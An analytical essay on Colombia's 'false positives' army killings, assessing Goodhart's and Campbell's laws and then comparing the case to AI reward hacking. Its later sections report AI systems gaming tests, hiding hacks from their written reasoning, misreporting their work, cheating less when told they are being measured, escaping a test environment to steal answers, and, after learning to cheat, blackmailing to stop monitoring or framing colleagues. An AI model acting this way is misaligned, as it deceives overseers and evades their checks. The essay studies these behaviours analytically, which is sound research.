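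Collusion with paramilitaries accounts for some of the earlier killings. At the La Popa battalion, paramilitaries generally chose the victims and handed them over to soldiers, who reported them as combat kills, according to Colombia One's *Colombia's JEP Condemns Military Members Over 'False Positives'* (2025). This let the paramilitaries get rid of people they wanted dead and gave the battalion kills to report. Even without the rewards, the paramilitaries might have killed some of these people themselves, though others might have lived.

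This explanation fits the later years less well. The main paramilitary federation demobilised between 2003 and 2007, though splinter groups survived, and the false positives peaked in 2007. The JEP's judges attribute the earlier killings to a mixture of causes and those from 2005 to a policy centred on the body count. Radio Santa Fe reports that about three-quarters of the deaths they have established for 2002–2008 date from 2005 or later. The rewards therefore probably explain more of the killing in 2007 than in 2002.

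Officials first called the killings isolated cases. When the JEP published its figure of 6,402 in 2021, Uribe challenged it to "present evidence for every one of the 6.000 false positive cases". He called the human rights groups that supplied some of its records "politically motivated and sworn enemies of my government". But most of the JEP's sources were state institutions, and their records show the same rise. Jacqueline Castillo, whose brother Jaime disappeared in 2008 and was found in a mass grave 635 kilometres from home, told an interviewer that the figure helped prove these were not "isolated or rare cases".

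The JEP's judges similarly concluded that the crimes were too general and systematic to have purely local explanations and must have followed national patterns and policies, according to the Comisión Colombiana de Juristas' *Boletin 71*. This convincingly rebuts the claim that a few bad units were responsible. It doesn't settle whether the rewards were the common cause, since hatred of supposed guerrilla supporters could also have spread through a national army.

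Juan Manuel Santos, who became defence minister in 2006 and later president, called the pressure to produce body counts the "original sin" in his 2021 testimony to Colombia's Truth Commission (Falah, 2026, *JEP Invites Former Presidents Uribe and Santos to Testify on False Positives*), though he added that Uribe had not opposed changing the doctrine. Santos said he had dismissed the first reports as "rumors without evidence" and had begun to act in 2007, after credible sources came to him. He had an interest in appearing as the minister who stopped the killings, but he was also criticising a system he had overseen in its worst year.

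Many of the soldiers who describe the rewards have a more direct interest in doing so, because testimony to the JEP earns leniency. In June 2026 the tribunal ended the prosecution of 35 soldiers from a battalion in Santander who had told what they knew and taken part in restorative work with victims, according to El País' *JEP extingue la acción penal a 35 militares vinculados a falsos positivos* (2026). In its Caribbean coast case, the JEP waived prosecution 79 times. A soldier who blames pressure from above gives the judges useful information and makes himself look less guilty.

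Some of the testimony is harder to dismiss. Semana's *Falsos positivos* (2026) reports that a retired general who had commanded the 7th Brigade admitted in June 2026 to giving out a hundred commendations for irregular kills. Like General Navarrete, he was describing his own conduct, not pressure from above. For their decision on the ten generals, the judges also checked their evidence against the army's operational, intelligence and administrative records. The statistical results in Acemoglu and colleagues do not depend on confessions to the JEP, because CINEP collected its data before the tribunal existed.

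## How well do Goodhart's and Campbell's laws fit the case, and what carries over to AI?

Campbell's law fits the killings better than Goodhart's because it covers damage to the measured activity as well as to the measure.

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, in writing about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording and adds that later writers have stretched the term until its meaning may be ambiguous. The best-known version is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In both versions, a number becomes less informative to officials once they use it to control what it measures.

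In the mid-1970s Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, argued that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more pressure people will be under to falsify it, and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to ...". One of his examples was the share of crimes that American police forces reported as solved. Police could falsely improve this figure by not recording complaints. They could also corrupt the justice process itself by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some he had probably not committed.

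In Colombia, soldiers corrupted the body count with false radio messages and invented informants, and they corrupted the war itself by committing murder. Campbell's police example does not capture how the two were connected. Because the Colombian army expected a body, soldiers had to kill someone to fake a combat kill, whereas a policeman can falsify a crime figure at his desk.

### Vietnam and the Philippines

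Campbell used the body count as an example. Early in the Vietnam War, he wrote, American and South Vietnamese estimates of enemy casualties were unverifiable and implausibly large. American officials replaced them with the body count, a stricter measure that included only bodies the enemy left on the battlefield. Commanders then began to judge battalions by it, and senior officers passed the pressure down. Having bodies to count became a goal in itself, alongside or in place of older goals such as controlling territory.

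He linked this to My Lai, where American soldiers murdered hundreds of villagers in 1968. Campbell wrote that Lieutenant William Calley, whom a court martial convicted of murder, was "merely engaged in getting bodies to count" for a weekly report. He offered no evidence about Calley's motives, and "merely" leaves out hatred, fear and orders. He also admitted that the evidence for his laws was mostly anecdotal. His account of the body count's origin is more useful. Officials adopted it to stop people exaggerating, and requiring a body does stop exaggeration on paper. But a body doesn't establish who the dead person was, and requiring one gives a soldier who wants to cheat a reason to kill.

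Acemoglu and colleagues quote American Vietnam veterans who describe rewards much like Colombia's. Officers set production quotas for their units and needed high body counts for promotion, and in one unit a confirmed kill earned three days' leave at the beach. One soldier recalled the rule of thumb that anyone dead and Vietnamese was Viet Cong. The veterans described soldiers counting dead civilians as enemies, but Colombian units went further and had recruiters bring victims from hundreds of kilometres away.

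In the Philippines, a police officer told Amnesty International that headquarters secretly paid 8,000 to 15,000 pesos (roughly US$160 to US$300) for each person killed in an anti-drug "encounter" and nothing for an arrest. Amnesty concluded that the payments had encouraged systematic killings of civilians. Colombia's Directive 29, by contrast, also offered money for captures, though units had other reasons to prefer kills.

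People write about these cases because they went badly, so the cases can't show how often rewards for kills lead to murder. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that stronger incentives for public servants in developing countries have generally worked, mostly where someone monitored the results. A largely unmonitored scheme for nurses in India backfired. Monitoring is not part of either law, but in Colombia the strength of the local courts helps explain where the killings rose most.

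### Reported kills, real kills and security

Colombia's government wanted security, but its army counted reported kills. Those reports could be false, and even an accurately reported kill might do nothing for security.

The official statistics were plainly inflated. They imply guerrilla losses of more than 50,000 for 2002–2007, which would have required the guerrillas to replace their entire force roughly every two years. Recruitment may explain some of the excess, and the total includes captures and demobilisations, so it can't be used to work out how many kills were false.

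In 2007, the worst year, the army reported 2,983 combat kills, and the JEP's merged records contain 1,624 false positive victims. If the army's total included all of these victims, more than half of its reported kills were murders. If we count only the 856 deaths that the judges have established so far, the share is roughly 29%.

Even an accurate count of guerrillas killed would have been a poor measure of security. Guerrilla groups can replace dead fighters or move elsewhere, and soldiers who kill aggressively may turn local people against the army. General Montoya's alleged ranking of battalions put a few kills above dozens of demobilisations, so it would have misled the army even if every report had been true. Auditors could have exposed the murders by examining the bodies, but they could not have learned from them whether killing guerrillas made anyone safer.

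El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. If soldiers had only invented deaths on paper, that would have been an example of the weak form. The murders fit the strong form, at least for the people the Democratic Security policy was supposed to protect. This does not settle whether the policy as a whole made Colombia safer.

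### Which kind of Goodhart failure?

Manheim and Garrabrant divide failures of this kind into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four apply to Colombia to some degree.

Regressional failure happens because a proxy matches its goal only imperfectly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of intelligent agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. An army that ranks its battalions by kills will misjudge some of them even if every report is true, because some are posted where there are more guerrillas to fight. Extremal failure happens when people push a measure beyond the range in which it used to track the goal. The 10th Armoured Brigade risked this by repeatedly raising its kill targets. Causal failure happens when people raise the proxy but get no closer to the goal, because the proxy was never a cause of the goal. Real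 combat kills that didn't improve security would be an example.

The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law fits the murders best. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes this variant as adversaries trying to game the chosen proxy. The other three variants can occur in an army where everyone reports honestly, but a false positive requires someone who understands how headquarters counts kills and exploits that for leave, money or promotion.

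The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful as a category. The Colombian case supports this objection. A teacher who coaches pupils for one particular test and a colonel who orders murders are both gaming a proxy, and the label doesn't distinguish them. The post also notes that the adversarial variant is defined by what agents do, whereas at least the regressional and extremal variants are defined statistically. A single case can therefore easily belong to more than one variant.

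The army's promotions show how gaming a measure and selecting on it can overlap. Individual soldiers gamed the kill count, and the army then selected the men who had gamed it most. It gave new commands to officers from Fured 1, the special unit whose reported kills in 2006 were all illegal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the damage from optimising a measure depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. When very large gaps are fairly common, picking the highest scorers can mean picking mostly for error. The promotions only illustrate this theorem, and testing whether it applies here would require a study of the errors in every unit's reports.

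A more serious difficulty is that both laws are usually explained with stories about a well-meaning official who trusts a misleading number. Montoya has refused to accept responsibility, but if the JEP is right that he created ways to cover up the crimes, at least one man at the top of the army was not misled. Goodhart's law would then be a better description of how the public came to believe it was winning the war than of what the army command believed.

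### How the killings resemble specification gaming

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Specification gaming, which AI researchers often call reward hacking, means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. For example, a coding model might write a program that exits before the tests run, so that no test fails.

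Such cheating can also harm outsiders, so the damage can extend beyond the score, as Campbell's law warns. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while searching for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

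Colombian units wrote most of the evidence about their own kills. AI models usually don't write the tests that score them, so the resemblance on this point is partial. It is closer when developers rely on a model's own account of its work, including the reasoning it writes before it answers.

Google has published an example from a small training run, outside any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a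 comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as a reason Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Google's result supports the comparison with units that produced their own paperwork, because it shows that pressure on an agent's account of its conduct can make the account look better while the conduct gets worse. But soldiers who made sure that powder marks would fit their story meant to deceive investigators. Google's result can occur without any intent to deceive, because training that penalises certain words will make those words rarer.

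Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came closer to false reporting in one test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that, for some apparently honest solutions, the numbers the model said it had used differed slightly from those in the code, but by enough to change what the solution did.

For an artillery battalion with little reason to be in combat, murder was an easier way to report kills than fighting. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found a similar pattern in coding models. Gui gave the models problems they had not seen, in an environment where the answers could not leak, and nearly every model still tried to recover the answer. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the version-control software's internal database, and finally the file system for newer code or hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems,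 as one would expect if cheating is most useful when honest work is least likely to succeed.

The evidence on local courts and on the 11th Brigade suggests that Colombian soldiers murdered fewer civilians when someone was likely to question the numbers. Peralice tested something comparable in AI models, using a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work covers a single task and was done in a couple of days, and Peralice calls it very tentative. It suggests that at least one recent model cheats less when its prompt mentions measurement, as an officer might if he expected an inspection.

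That makes low cheating rates in tests harder to interpret. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a comparison published in December 2026 by Gray Swan, an AI security company, which used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA gives 4.1% for both Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. On peralice's unfinished benchmark, the same two Claude models cheated about 10% and 30% of the time, so the rates depend heavily on the test. Still, the spread between companies is so wide that frequent cheating can't be an unavoidable result of training on imperfect measures.

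### Where the comparison breaks down

Colombian soldiers knew what the army was for and that they were committing murder. They took victims' identity papers and put weapons on the bodies because they understood what an honest investigator would otherwise conclude. What a model understands when it cheats is much less clear. Gui thinks the coding models had learned a shortcut in training environments that leaked answers, and that their searches were no sign of intelligence. Fable 5.2's response to a sentence about measurement suggests something more flexible, but it is far from enough to show that the model understands wrongdoing as a soldier does.

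Soldiers also had aims apart from the body count, such as leave, money and promotion, and some feared for their posts. They acted within a hierarchy in which a colonel could demand kills and another officer, such as General Salgado, could refuse to accept the numbers. The economic model of the killings reflects this by giving the officer fixed preferences and changing what he stands to gain. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward changes the AI model itself.

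This matters when the reward goes away. False positives fell steeply after the rewards and checks changed, although the government dismissed few of the soldiers. A model can carry a habit from training into situations where it is no longer rewarded, as Gui's models seem to have done when they searched for answers that were not there. The army's nearest equivalent to training was promotion, which changed who was in command, and that change could have outlasted any single bonus.

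A model that learns to game its rewards may also start to misbehave in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. The model was given 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that it could pass only by cheating, along with hints about how to cheat. It was then tested for misconduct unrelated to coding. In one scenario it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor the model, and in another it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules in order to expand its own role. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. InternetUA reports that an Anthropic study from August 2026 also found that models which learned to cheat in training later engaged in more serious misconduct.

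The Colombian evidence offers no good parallel to this. Soldiers who killed to raise the body count also paid for false intelligence and misused secret funds, but those acts served the killings. They don't show that gaming a number made the soldiers behave worse in general. Jose and Stastny's experiment therefore supports a point about AI training that the killings could not establish.

Attempts to stop a model's cheating from spreading to other misconduct further separate the AI case from the Colombian one. When researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but its other misconduct stayed close to that of models that had never cheated. Another group, using different models, found no measurable benefit from such instructions. If the instructions do work, it is because a developer can decide that fooling a faulty coding test is allowed,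 whereas a commander could not make the murder of a civilian acceptable by permitting it.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same idea beforehand by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of cheating and kept that view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents, with misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across the runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.
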